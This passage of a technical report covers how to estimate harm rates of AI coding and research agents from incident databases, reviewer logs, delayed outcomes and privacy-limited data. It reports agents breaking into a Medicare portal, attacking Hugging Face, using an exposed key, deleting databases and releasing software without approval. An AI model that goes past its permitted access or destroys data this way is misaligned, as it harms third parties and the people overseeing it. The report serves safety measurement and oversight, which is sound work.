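Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them and counting how many of the next catch carry a mark. The same method, capture–recapture, can estimate how many incidents two databases have both missed. If database A holds $n_A$ incidents, database B holds $n_B$, and $m$ are in both, the estimated total is

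$$\hat N = \frac{n_A \, n_B}{m}$$

Suppose database A contains 60 incidents, database B contains 40, and 24 are in both. A therefore contains 60% of B's incidents. If B's incidents are a fair sample of all incidents, A also contains 60% of all incidents, so the total is 100. Together the databases contain 76 different incidents, so 24 are missing from both.

This works if inclusion in one database doesn't make inclusion in the other more likely, if both cover the same kinds of event over the same period, and if somebody can reliably match their records. Suppose there were 1,000 harms, but only 100 reached the news, and both databases draw entirely on the news. A picks up 60 of the 100 and B picks up 40, with 24 in common. The formula again gives 100, which is the number of harms in the news. The other 900 could not have entered either database, so the overlap contains no information about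 them.

The real databases closely resemble this example. Mengesha and colleagues think the AIID and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor probably draw on substantially the same sources, most of them news reports. Matching incidents across databases is also difficult. The OECD's monitor groups articles in a rolling four-day window, so a story that resurfaces a month later can become a second incident. AIAAIC and the AIID also use different data fields. If four of the 24 shared incidents went unmatched, the estimate would rise from 100 to 120.

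*Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) applies the idea to several reporting systems at once. Its model records which systems reported each incident and estimates how many incidents none of them reported. With three or more systems, a statistician can allow for some of them sharing sources. But the estimate always depends on some assumption about the unreported incidents that the data can't test.

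For agents, capture–recapture would work better with sources that get their reports in different ways, such as a company's support tickets and its insurer's claims. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report by insurers and AI researchers, proposes a shared database that would combine public incidents with insurers' private data. Even with separate sources, a large loss is more likely than a small one to appear in both the tickets and the claims, which would make the estimated total too low unless the analyst estimates large and small losses separately.

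### Trends that separate harm from exposure

In the study of posts on X, the number of incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a factor of 4.9. Over the same period, posts that passed the first screening rose by a factor of only 1.7, so a general increase in complaints doesn't explain the whole rise. But companies released several new agents in those months, and nobody counted the sessions. Writing $K$ for reports, $E$ for exposure and $\rho$ for the reporting rate, the change in the true rate $\theta$ between two periods is

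$$\frac{\theta_2}{\theta_1} = \frac{K_2/K_1}{E_2/E_1} \times \frac{\rho_1}{\rho_2}$$

If agent use tripled and users became 1.6 times as likely to post about a given harm, the number of reported incidents would rise by a factor of 4.8 even if the risk per session stayed the same.

A constant reporting rate cancels out of this formula, so Mengesha and colleagues recommend estimating trends where levels are out of reach. They estimate harm and exposure separately for two periods and then compare their growth. Their main example concerns chatbots and self-harm among US users. The AIID had two matching records for 2024 and 12 for 2025, which looks like a sixfold increase in danger. Their other estimates show something quite different:

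| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations in which users sought support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Those in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share | 60% | 33% |

By these figures, total harm grew while harm per conversation fell by almost half. The fall isn't independent evidence, because Mengesha and colleagues calculated the number of harmful conversations by multiplying exposure by the share of undesired responses, which they derived from OpenAI's figures for its own models in difficult conversations. The drop from 60% to 33% is therefore OpenAI's reported improvement, weighted by use and extended to every other chatbot. After allowing for uncertainty in the four totals, Mengesha and colleagues estimate a 59% probability that use rose while harm per use fell.

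A trend alone also can't calibrate an estimate. Knowing that the risk has halved doesn't help an agent decide whether it is now 5% or 0.5% unless somebody has measured the level at least once.

### Near misses in aviation

Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics have sent confidential reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976, with some protection from penalties for honest mistakes. Many of the reports describe near misses, which reveal hazards before they kill anyone. Trout and colleagues want the US standards agency NIST to run a similar voluntary, anonymised database for AI, alongside mandatory disclosure of severe incidents.

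Such a database would reveal hazards well but wouldn't supply base rates. Kumar and colleagues point out that NASA says its own reports can't be used to estimate how often events occur or whether they are becoming more common. The reporting rate for near misses is unknown, as it is for accidents.

Near misses that software logs automatically are more useful for estimating a rate. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, split the probability of harm into the probability that the system fails and the probability that a failure gets through to do damage:

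$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{failure}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{failure}, \text{automation level})$$

Suppose the agents in the invented company try to delete protected data 500 times in 10 million sessions. Permissions or users stop 440 attempts, and 60 go through. The failure rate is 50 per million and 12% of failures do damage, so the harm rate is 6 per million. The company can estimate the failure rate from 500 events instead of 60, and if it later removes the agents' permission to delete, it can revise the 12% separately. This works only if the software records every stopped attempt, which a voluntary reporting scheme can't ensure.

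### What an agent incident report should contain

Public reports rarely contain enough detail to support such calculations. The Agent Incident Registry has no information on how safeguards performed in 390 of its 487 records, and none of the 487 establishes what access the agent's tools had. Ezell and colleagues propose what a report should include, and what developers and deployers should keep for investigators because it is too sensitive or bulky to put in every report:

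| | In the report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted logs, or the relevant parts that aren't sensitive | All inputs and outputs of the model and the software around it, with times and identifiers |
| System | Exact model and system version, links to public documentation, settings such as the random seed | Training details, a log of changes, secure access for rerunning the incident |
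| Tools | Name, version, permitted actions, the data and services they reach, access requirements | Calls attempted, data returned, errors, how the agent obtained access, the tool's state before and after |

When an agent deletes a database, comparing the tool's state before and after the incident is the closest thing to a sandbox's state check. The access details would show whether the agent held a production password, and the logs would show whether it had read the instruction to change nothing. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for a default period and extending that period for riskier uses, such as agents that can spend a user's money.

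Incident reports are meant to help find the causes of incidents, and checking harm estimates would take a few more details. The report would also need to include the agent's estimate from before the action, if it gave one, when the damage occurred, when somebody noticed it, and whether anyone restored the data. Srivastava and Sah would add the level of automation at the time of the failure, which most incident databases omit. The company has to supply the number of sessions that the same version ran in the same period, because a person reporting one lost database can't know it.

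### Which reports the law requires

Few harms by agents fall under a legal duty to report. This is the position in December 2026:

| Law | Who must report | In December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Applies |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Probably no practical effect yet |
| California, SB 53 | A handful of frontier developers | Applies |
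| New York, RAISE Act | A handful of frontier developers | Starts in January 2027 |

The entry for Article 73 reflects the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force in July 2026. The National Law Review's article *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* reports that the package postponed the duties for high-risk systems, some to 2 December 2027 and others to 2 August 2028. Article 73 relies on the postponed rules to determine which systems are high-risk, so the reporting duty most likely won't apply until those rules do.

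A repeat of the Replit deletion would probably trigger none of these duties. Article 55 applies to the company that provides the underlying model, not to one that merely builds an agent on it. Mengesha and colleagues add that the Act's definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that most people would call serious. The California and New York laws cover only catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control. Where a duty applies, the company reports to a public authority, and none of the laws requires the authority to publish the report.

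## Blocked actions and delayed harms

Even if a company logged every action its agents proposed and published every harm it knew about, some outcomes would still be missing. Nobody learns what an action would have done if a person or a filter blocks it, and harm from an action that runs may occur or come to light after the company has stopped looking.

### Outcomes that depend on a decision

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) studies missing outcomes of this kind in bail decisions. The court finds out whether a defendant would return without committing another crime only if the judge releases him. Judges also notice things that aren't in the data, such as behaviour in the courtroom, so released defendants may be safer than jailed ones with the same recorded data. Medical researchers have studied a related problem, verification bias, since at least 1983. As *Target Recoverability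 under Selective Labels* (2026) explains, the measured accuracy of a diagnostic test can be wrong if doctors confirm the diagnosis only in patients they select.

For the coding agent, suppose a reviewer remembers which projects have test settings that point at the live database, and this knowledge isn't in the log. The agent proposes 1,000 test commands and rates each at 5%. It is exactly right, since 50 of them would do harm. The reviewer stops 100:

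| | Would do harm | Would do no harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed | 10 | 890 | 900 |
| Blocked | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The log contains outcomes only for the allowed commands. It shows 10 harms in 900 runs, or 1.1%, so a correct estimate of 5% looks more than four times too high. If the developer retrains the agent to answer 1.1%, and then removes the reviewer because the risk looks low, 5% of the commands will do harm. The log would look the same whether none or all of the blocked commands were dangerous, so on its own it is consistent with any overall rate between 1% and 11%.

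The bias arises because the reviewer knows something that the agent doesn't. If software blocked every command the agent rates above 20%, the outcomes of commands rated 5% would be a fair sample, but there would be no outcomes for commands rated above 20%. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, point out that standard corrections for biased samples often fail in this situation, even when the data contain everything the decision-maker saw. These corrections give extra weight to observed cases that resemble the missing ones, so they don't help if nothing similar ever ran.

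### Approval is a poor safety label

Reviewers' decisions are a poor substitute for missing outcomes. Counting approved commands as safe and rejected ones as harmful would mislabel many dangerous commands, because reviewers often approve them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for coding sessions in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) stopped it. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session and about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts.

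Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Suppose 0.1% of commands are dangerous, and users reject 13.6% of those and 3% of the rest. Then 0.089% of approved commands would be dangerous, so approval is almost no evidence that a command is safe. Rejection is also a poor label for harm, because more than 99% of rejected commands would be harmless.

The testers were not working on their own projects, and a developer whose real database was at risk might read the prompts more carefully. Anthropic published the study to support replacing most of these prompts with an automatic filter. Because only the text of the prompt had changed, approving it never ran anything dangerous. The study therefore measures whether people stop commands that look dangerous to an expert, and it produced no outcome labels.

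Anthropic's filter blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. That is good for users, but it leaves fewer outcomes for checking harm estimates. If the commands had been real, the human reviewers' log would contain outcomes for 910 of them, and the filter's log for only 116. After a block, Claude usually finds a safer way to continue or asks the user, so a session that ends well isn't evidence that the blocked command was safe.

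### What differences between reviewers reveal

A command that one reviewer blocks might have run if a more lenient colleague had been on duty. Lakkaraju's team uses similar differences between judges in a method called contraction. It starts with the cases of the most lenient judge, who released nearly everyone, and has an algorithm remove the defendants it rates riskiest until the share still released matches that of a stricter judge. The crimes committed by the defendants still released show whether the algorithm would have chosen better than the stricter judge. This tests how well an algorithm ranks cases, but not whether its probabilities are right.

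The same differences can also narrow down the overall rate of harm. Add a lenient reviewer to the example, and let chance decide who handles each command:

| | Strict reviewer | Lenient reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Commands reviewed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Allowed | 900 | 980 |
| Harms among the allowed | 10 | 34 |
| Blocked, outcome unknown | 100 | 20 |
| Possible overall rate of harm | 1.0–11.0% | 3.4–5.4% |

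Both reviewers see the same mix of commands, so, ignoring chance variation, the true rate must lie in both ranges. This rules out 1.1% but not 5%.

Chen, Li and Mao (2023), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, set out the conditions. Among actions with the same recorded features, the choice of reviewer must be unrelated to the danger, and reviewers must differ in how much they allow. A reviewer must also affect the recorded outcome only by deciding whether the action runs. These conditions often fail for coding agents. Developers usually approve their own agents' commands, so a careful reviewer may also have a carefully built project. A reviewer who approves a command and then watches it, ready to interrupt, can also change the outcome.

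With one more assumption, the two reviewers give an exact figure. Write $H$ for the number of harms and $A$ for the number of allowed commands:

$$\theta = \frac{H_{\text{lenient}} - H_{\text{strict}}}{A_{\text{lenient}} - A_{\text{strict}}} = \frac{34 - 10}{980 - 900} = 30\%$$

The true rate is 5%, so the formula is wrong by a factor of six. It assumes that the 80 additional commands the lenient reviewer allowed are as dangerous as the average command, but they aren't, because strict reviewers block the commands that look worst. Chen and colleagues consider this assumption too strong and derive bounds for cases where it fails.

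A single filter that treats everyone alike removes the differences in leniency between reviewers. A company could reintroduce such differences by making the filter slightly more lenient in a random share of sessions, but it would have to accept the additional harm.

### Limiting what the hidden outcomes could be

If there is only one reviewer, an analyst can still state how different the blocked actions might be. Mansouri (2026), in *Hidden Tails*, does this with a number $\Gamma$ (gamma). Among actions with the same recorded features, the odds of harm for the hidden cases may be at most $\Gamma$ times the odds for the observed ones, and at least $1/\Gamma$ times. If $p$ is the observed rate of harm, the highest rate allowed for the hidden cases is

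$$q_+ = \frac{\Gamma p}{1 - p + \Gamma p}$$

Mansouri uses this limit to bound the average of a predictor's largest errors, but it also works for a plain rate of harm. These are the overall rates that fit the strict reviewer's log:

| $\Gamma$ | Possible overall rate of harm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% |
| 2 | 1.1–1.2% |
| 10 | 1.0–2.0% |
| 60 | 1.0–5.0% |
| No limit | 1.0–11.0% |

In the example, the odds of harm are 40 to 60 for blocked commands and 10 to 890 for allowed ones, a ratio of about 59. An analyst who chose $\Gamma = 10$, which sounds cautious, would get a range that excludes the true value. The analyst can't tell from the log which $\Gamma$ is right. It has to be larger when the reviewer is better at spotting danger.

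### Running the blocked actions in a sandbox

Unlike a judge, a software company can find out what would have happened by restoring a copy of the project as it was when the reviewer stepped in and running the blocked command there. If it runs 20 of the 100 blocked commands, chosen at random, and eight do harm, the 95% interval for the blocked group's harm rate is about 19% to 64%. Combined with the known outcomes of the allowed commands, this gives an overall harm rate between about 2.9% and 7.4%. That range excludes the misleading 1.1%, and calculating it doesn't require a guess at $\Gamma$.

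This works only if the software saved the state when the action was blocked, including the agent's messages if the run is to continue afterwards. The copy must also keep whatever made the action dangerous. If the researcher replaces the live database with a dummy, every test that pointed at the original must point at the dummy instead, or a dangerous command will look safe.

Choosing blocked actions at random is simple, but rebuilding their states takes work, and some actions are more informative than others. Mansouri ranks cases with hidden outcomes by how much revealing each outcome would reduce uncertainty about the predictor's losses, per unit of resources spent. In a test on loan records with known repayments, Mansouri hid some outcomes and then recovered about 16% of them. Recovering them in ranked order removed a median of 61% of the uncertainty, compared with 16% for random recovery.

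The ranking depends on the measure of loss. With squared error, a blocked command rated 50% has a loss of 0.25 whether or not it is harmful, so running it gives no new information about the Brier score. A command rated 5% has a loss of 0.0025 if it is harmless and 0.9025 if it is harmful. Checking whether the 50% estimates are calibrated would still require running some of the commands rated 50%.

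Some actions can't be run even in a copy, because their effects depend on outside people or services. Doctors face a similar limit when a treatment decision prevents anyone from seeing whether a patient would have recovered. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) asks experts for their best guess about such patients and evaluates these cases separately from those with observed outcomes. Agent researchers could do the same for actions they can't run. Keeping these actions separate from those with observed outcomes seems wise, because the judges of unexecuted actions in earlier sections were right only about 80% of the time.

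### Harm that happens late and harm found late

If an agent puts a password on a public website in April, the harm may not happen until October, when a thief uses the password. If someone changes the password in May, there may never be any harm. Insecure code can similarly sit in a product for a year before somebody exploits it. Until the harm happens, the label for the agent's action is undecided.

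The emptied database table, by contrast, was fully damaged within seconds. Although the damage was discovered late, a better inspection on the same day would have produced the right label.

In June 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model provided a well-documented case of late discovery. During internal training and evaluation, an agent with the task of researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, and opened non-public files. It was 18 June in the United States and early on 19 June in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents tabled in the Australian parliament:

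| Australian date | Days since the breach | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | 0 | The agent enters the portal |
| 12 August | 54 | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date |
| 10 September | 83 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal |
| 11 September | 84 | The agency's staff see the email |
| 15 September | 88 | They confirm the vulnerability |

A researcher with a 30-day window would have labelled this run harmless. With a 60-day window, the label would have depended on whose records the researcher used, because OpenAI knew by day 54 but the agency didn't know until day 84. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would also look at why government systems had failed to detect the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

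Waiting longer would not necessarily have revealed the breach. OpenAI found it because its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July led the company to review earlier runs, billions of them according to Information Age. In October, The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reported that OpenAI was reviewing its agents' testing back to November 2025, so even labels almost a year old could still change.

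OpenAI's description of the harm also changed. The company said in an email on 10 September that its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. On 28 September it published *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), which relays that statement, lists credentials among what the model retrieved. If the defined harm were "the agent obtains a credential", the label would have changed from 0 to 1 between those dates, about three months after the breach.

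### Correcting for harms that haven't surfaced

Censoring is the loss of outcomes that occur after observation has stopped. Advertisers have the same problem, because a customer may click on an advert today and buy the product next week. *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (2019) describes an influential solution by Olivier Chapelle. A customer who has clicked but not bought may still buy later, or may never buy. Chapelle therefore fits two models together, one for whether the purchase will ever happen and one for how long it takes.

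For agents, let $p$ be the probability that an action leads to harm and $\tau$ the average number of days before the harm surfaces. If the delays follow an exponential distribution, as Chapelle assumes, the share of harms that surface within $t$ days is

$$F(t) = 1 - e^{-t/\tau}$$

With an average delay of 60 days, $1 - e^{-0.5}$, or 39%, of the harms appear within a 30-day window. Ten observed harms then imply a total of $10/0.39 \approx 25$, 15 of which have yet to appear. This estimate is quite uncertain because the observed count varies by chance. The 95% interval for a count of ten is about 5 to 18, so the total could be from 12 to 47.

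The model also shows how much a quiet period is worth. The probability of seeing no harm by day $t$ is

$$P(\text{no harm seen by day } t) = (1-p) + p\,e^{-t/\tau}$$

where the first term covers harmless actions and the second covers harms that haven't surfaced. An action that started with a 5% risk still has a 3.1% chance of turning out harmful after 30 quiet days, 1.9% after 60 and 0.3% after 180.

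Ignoring the delay makes a newer version of an agent look safer than an older one that does harm at the same rate. Suppose two versions each take 1,000 actions, 25 of which do harm. If the older version's actions are 90 days old and the newer version's are 10 days old, about 19 of the older version's harms will have surfaced, compared with about four of the newer version's.

The correction depends heavily on the average delay. The average of the delays seen so far is too low, because a 30-day window misses any delay longer than 30 days. If the true average is 60 days, the delays inside the window average only about 14. With 14 in the formula, ten observed harms give an estimated total of about 11, while the true average would give about 25. Fitting both models together avoids this mistake because it also uses the cases with no observed harm. With only 30 days of data, though, it can barely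 distinguish a few quick harms from many slow ones.

Delays also needn't follow an exponential distribution, since errors that surface in the monthly billing run will arrive in bursts. In *A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction*, Yoshikawa and Imai (2018) estimate the shape of the distribution from the data, and their model predicted better than the exponential one on a real advertising dataset. *Delayed Feedback Modeling for the Entire Space Conversion Rate Prediction* (2020) sorts delays into one bin per day, with a last bin for everything later.

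These models usually assume that the pattern of delays stays the same, but according to *Capturing Conversion Rate Fluctuation during Sales Promotions* (2023), this assumption fails during sales promotions. A review like OpenAI's would similarly disturb the pattern by revealing months of old harms at once.

*Follow the Prophet* (2021) sets a maximum delay, after which a click without a purchase permanently counts as a "no." Harm from a leaked password has no natural maximum delay, so it is cleaner to ask the agent for the probability of harm within a fixed period, such as 90 days, and to state that the score excludes later harms. Harms that never surface are an underreporting problem, which no delay model can correct.

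### Step limits and early signs

Sandboxes largely solve late discovery, because a state check can inspect the database as soon as the run ends, but they miss harm that happens after the run. The run stops at a step limit, and the researcher wipes the machine before a thief could find an exposed password. The step limit also censors the effects of later actions more than those of earlier ones. If the limit is 50 steps, a configuration change at step 10 has 40 steps in which to cause damage, while the same change at step 45 has five, so actions near the end look safer than they are. Researchers can sometimes extend the run, for example by moving the clock forward and starting the monthly billing job, but they can't do much about harms that depend on outsiders' decisions.

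For those harms, the practical option is a substitute label, an early sign that a check can detect at once. The exposure of an access key is an obvious candidate. OpenAI's review found that its agents had come across an exposed key in the Australian state of Victoria and used it to query a health agency's reporting system, as IT-Online reports (how much of that information should have been accessible is unclear). Exposed keys do get used, then, but one case doesn't show how often. The missing number is the second factor in

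$$P(\text{misuse}) = P(\text{key exposed}) \times P(\text{misuse} \mid \text{key exposed})$$

Suppose that 5% of an agent's uploads expose a key and that thieves misuse 2% of exposed keys within 90 days. The chance that an upload leads to misuse in that period is then 0.1%, so an estimate of 5% is calibrated for exposure but fifty times too high for misuse. A security team can measure how often exposed keys are misused if it places decoy keys where real keys leak. Decoy keys grant no access but trigger an alert whenever someone tries to use them.

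The two labels can even rank risks in opposite orders. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* examines this problem for courts, where arrest often stands in for crime, and shows that adding information to a model can make its predictions of the real outcome worse. Suppose some projects have a scanner that searches for exposed keys and cancels them. These projects will have more recorded exposures than the others, but less misuse. A monitor trained on recorded exposures would rate the scanned projects as more dangerous. Running the same scanner on every project before assigning labels removes the difference in recording, but the monitor still needs data on actual misuse to learn that cancelling keys makes a project safer.

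## Privacy limits on using deployment data

An exposed key can be matched with its misuse six months later only if someone has kept a record of the key until then. The same is true of patient files, customer tables and anything else an agent has handled. Companies have good reasons to delete or hide such records sooner, and sometimes a legal or contractual duty to do so.

Even ordinary chats contain private material. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) used a model to score 5,000 conversations with Claude, and about 10% contained information that could identify a person, a small group or a specific organisation. Agent logs probably contain more private material, because an agent collects material on its own, while a chat user chooses what to paste in. A coding agent that searches a project may copy the database password into its log, and an agent that works from screenshots records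 whatever else is open on the screen. Users also give agents secrets on request. Anthropic found that when Claude Code stopped on its own, 12% of the stops were to ask for missing credentials, tokens or access.

Much deployment data concerns people who never used the agent, such as the patient whose record it retrieves or the colleague whose email it summarises. These people can't opt out because they don't know about the session.

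### Who can see what

The evidence for a single outcome label is usually spread over several parties:

| | Can usually see | Usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Requests to the model and its replies, if it stores them | What happened in a customer's systems afterwards |
| Company deploying the agent | Whole sessions, its own databases, backups and complaints | Other companies' sessions |
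| User | Their own session and the damage they notice | Everyone else's sessions |
| Outside researcher | Published totals and volunteered logs | Private logs |
| Incident investigator | Whatever the companies kept and hand over | Deleted logs, and most sessions that went well |

For the deleted customer table, the deploying company is in the best position, since it holds both the command and the database.

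Contracts and settings further limit what the developer can see. Tamkin and colleagues left business customers out of their published results, including those with zero-retention agreements. For internal safety work, they also analysed some API traffic but excluded certain trusted organisations with such agreements.

Opt-outs also leave gaps in the data. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which groups at Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR each studied about 250,000 conversations. METR's sample consisted of Claude Code sessions from consumers who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models. It therefore contains nothing from company accounts, where live customer databases are presumably most common.

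### What the GDPR allows

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers deployment data about an identifiable person. Under the purpose limitation principle in Article 5, a company must collect personal data for specified purposes and may not later process it in ways incompatible with them. A shop that stored agent sessions to answer customers' questions therefore can't assume it may reuse them to check harm estimates.

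The same article treats further use for scientific research or statistics as compatible with the original purpose, provided there are safeguards. A matching exception for storage, quoted in PANELFIT's *Related articles and recitals*, a guide to the regulation, lets organisations keep data longer if they process it solely for research, statistics or archiving in the public interest. A company that also trained its next agent on the logs would have trouble relying on this exception. It is unclear from Article 5 whether a company's study of its own product counts as research or statistics.

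Data minimisation, another principle in Article 5, limits the data to what the purpose requires. Scoring an estimate requires very little data, but a person or program may have to inspect the emails or the customer table to assign the label.

Truly anonymous data falls outside the regulation. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, has drafted three tests for anonymity, and Anthropic applies them to its own releases in the *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026). No combination of attributes can be unique to one person, nobody must be able to match the data with information about the same person held elsewhere, and the data must not support a specific conclusion about an individual. Adding a late outcome label requires the kind of matching that the second test rules out, so a company has to match actions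 with outcomes before it anonymises the data, and it can't attach any harm that surfaces later.

### Removing identifiers

If a company strips access keys from its logs and a thief later uses one, the security team knows which key it was but can't tell which agent action exposed it, so that action keeps its label of 0. Similarly, the team can't match a customer's complaint about lost data to an action if the log no longer holds the customer's account number.

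Tang and colleagues removed names, email addresses, phone numbers and credentials from their episodes of misalignment. This did little harm to the study because the developer's objection appears in the same session as the agent's action.

To keep keys from the researcher, the company can replace each one with a code computed from the key and a secret number. If a key is later involved in a theft, the company repeats the computation and looks for the same code. Anyone who has the secret number can still link the records to a person, so they aren't anonymous and the GDPR applies.

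### Summaries and minimum cluster sizes

Clio, which Anthropic now calls Anthropic Insights, is a tool for studying conversations without having people read them. A model answers a question about each conversation, such as what the user wanted, and leaves out private details. Software groups similar answers into clusters and drops any cluster with too few conversations or accounts. A second model describes each remaining cluster from a sample of its answers, and an automatic auditor removes descriptions that still contain private information. In Tamkin and colleagues' test, the share of items with private information fell from 10% in the raw conversations to 1.5% in the first model's answers and zero in the cluster descriptions.

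The minimum size hides rare harms by design, and Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding them. In a sample of 250,000 conversations, for example, a minimum of 50 hides any harm that occurs in fewer than 1 in 5,000 conversations, and a minimum of 500 raises that threshold to 1 in 500. Anthropic plans to raise its minimums substantially in future studies.

Clustering can also hide harms that are common enough to pass a size threshold. At the rate that Tang and colleagues found for hard-to-reverse damage (11 episodes in 20,574 sessions), 250,000 sessions would contain about 134 cases. But the episodes they found included a rewritten version history, an unapproved software release and downgraded packages, and grouping sessions by topic would probably put these in different clusters. The minimum number of accounts would also hide a thousand deletions if they all came from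 one customer's agent.

A fixed question, such as "did the agent destroy data?", avoids the scattering because Clio counts the answers. Anthropic recommends such categories for measuring how common something is and warns against using cluster descriptions for that. The prompts that produce those descriptions slightly favor naming a harm, so the descriptions tend toward the most harmful interpretation. Similarly, if a question requires Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will name one, however small. Fixed questions still produce false alarms that outnumber rare harms, as in telemetry, and here researchers can't read the flagged sessions to weed them out.

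According to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data*, employees have no access to raw conversations in research on usage patterns. For safety work, the company switches off the minimum cluster sizes, and a few authorised employees can trace results to accounts and review flagged conversations.

Researchers disagree about how well the summaries protect privacy. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio that contained invented medical chats. Knowing only a patient's age, gender and one symptom, they extracted the medical history in up to 65% of cases, and the extracted histories were almost always correct. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that a team at Imperial College London had tried for two weeks to identify users from the pilot's results and failed. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did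 not consider attacks by people connected with a study, who may know its design in advance. Anthropic accepts that this general kind of attack is possible but thinks the difficulty would far outweigh the gain.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy replaces arguments about attackers with a mathematical guarantee. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, give the standard definition. Let $M$ be a program that publishes statistics with some randomness added. It is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $x$ and $x'$ that differ by one record, and any set $E$ of possible results,

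$$P(M(x) \in E) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P(M(x') \in E) + \delta$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0$, adding or removing one record changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most 1.65, so someone who sees the result learns little about whether a particular record was in the data.

Urania is a version of Clio with this guarantee. It adds noise to the cluster sizes, skips clusters whose noisy size is below a minimum, and writes each description from a few keywords, also selected with noise. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) uses a similar filter, with a minimum of 50 in a dataset of 2,000 records, so it would probably drop a pattern found in less than about 2.5% of the records.

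For a plain count to which each person adds at most one, both systems use discrete Laplace noise. The probability of adding the whole number $z$ is

$$P(\eta = z) = \frac{1-e^{-\varepsilon}}{1+e^{-\varepsilon}}\; e^{-\varepsilon |z|}$$

At $\varepsilon = 0.5$ the standard deviation is about 2.8, and the noise lies between −6 and 6 about 96% of the time, whether the count is 3 or 3,000. Suppose an agent gives each of four estimates 30,000 times, to 30,000 different people, and is perfectly calibrated:

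| Estimate | Actions | True harms | Likely published count | Implied rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30,000 | 3,000 | 2,994 to 3,006 | 9.98–10.02% |
| 1% | 30,000 | 300 | 294 to 306 | 0.98–1.02% |
| 0.1% | 30,000 | 30 | 24 to 36 | 0.08–0.12% |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 3 | −3 to 9 | 0–0.03% |

The privacy noise makes no practical difference to the first row, but it is so large relative to the last row that a published count of 3 could easily come from no harms. Even without the noise, three harms are too few to estimate a rate well, because chance alone gives such a count a standard deviation of about 1.7. Chance variation is larger than the privacy noise at counts above about eight.

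Privacy is much harder to protect when one person can appear many times. If each user can contribute up to 20 harmful actions, protecting the user takes noise about 20 times as large, with a standard deviation of about 57, which is enough to hide the 30 harms in the third row. Urania's guarantee covers one conversation, which keeps the noise small, but for a user with 20 conversations the factor of 1.65 becomes about 22,000, which is practically no guarantee. Neither per-user nor per-conversation protection covers a patient whose file appears in many different users' sessions.

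### Publishing only totals

A calibration study only has to publish a table like the one above, with or without noise. The number of actions and harms for each stated estimate is enough to calculate the Brier score, reliability and resolution. The company can match estimates with outcomes on its own servers and release only the table's four rows.

Readers then have to trust the labels, and the pilot with Stanford, Oxford and METR showed how hard they are for outsiders to check. The researchers wrote questions about conversations, Claude answered them, and only totals and cluster descriptions left Anthropic's servers. Since nobody could read the conversations, a badly worded question was hard to spot. The researchers could test their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats, but some that worked well there gave misleading categories on Claude traffic. Anthropic removed one of Oxford's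 questions from the results and calls the process slow and resource-intensive.

Outsiders could check harm labels somewhat better by supplying staged agent sessions with known outcomes. The company would mix these sessions into the data, and the outsiders could measure the labeller's error rates without seeing any customer logs. The measured rates would apply to real sessions only to the extent that the staged sessions resemble them.

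### Logs that people volunteer

Volunteered logs avoid most of these restrictions, so anyone can read and relabel them. But they are not a representative sample of users. Tang and colleagues say that the developers in their data lean towards early adopters, and that private projects and use inside organisations are underrepresented. In one of their two collections, Claude models account for 94.9% of the responses with a known model, which leaves too few from other models for a useful comparison.

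Public chats are less similar to agent work. Tamkin and colleagues found that many WildChat users wanted prompts for an image generator, and that LMSYS-Chat-1M contained many attempts to test a model's limits. OpenAI has still tried using WildChat in place of its own traffic to forecast how models behave.

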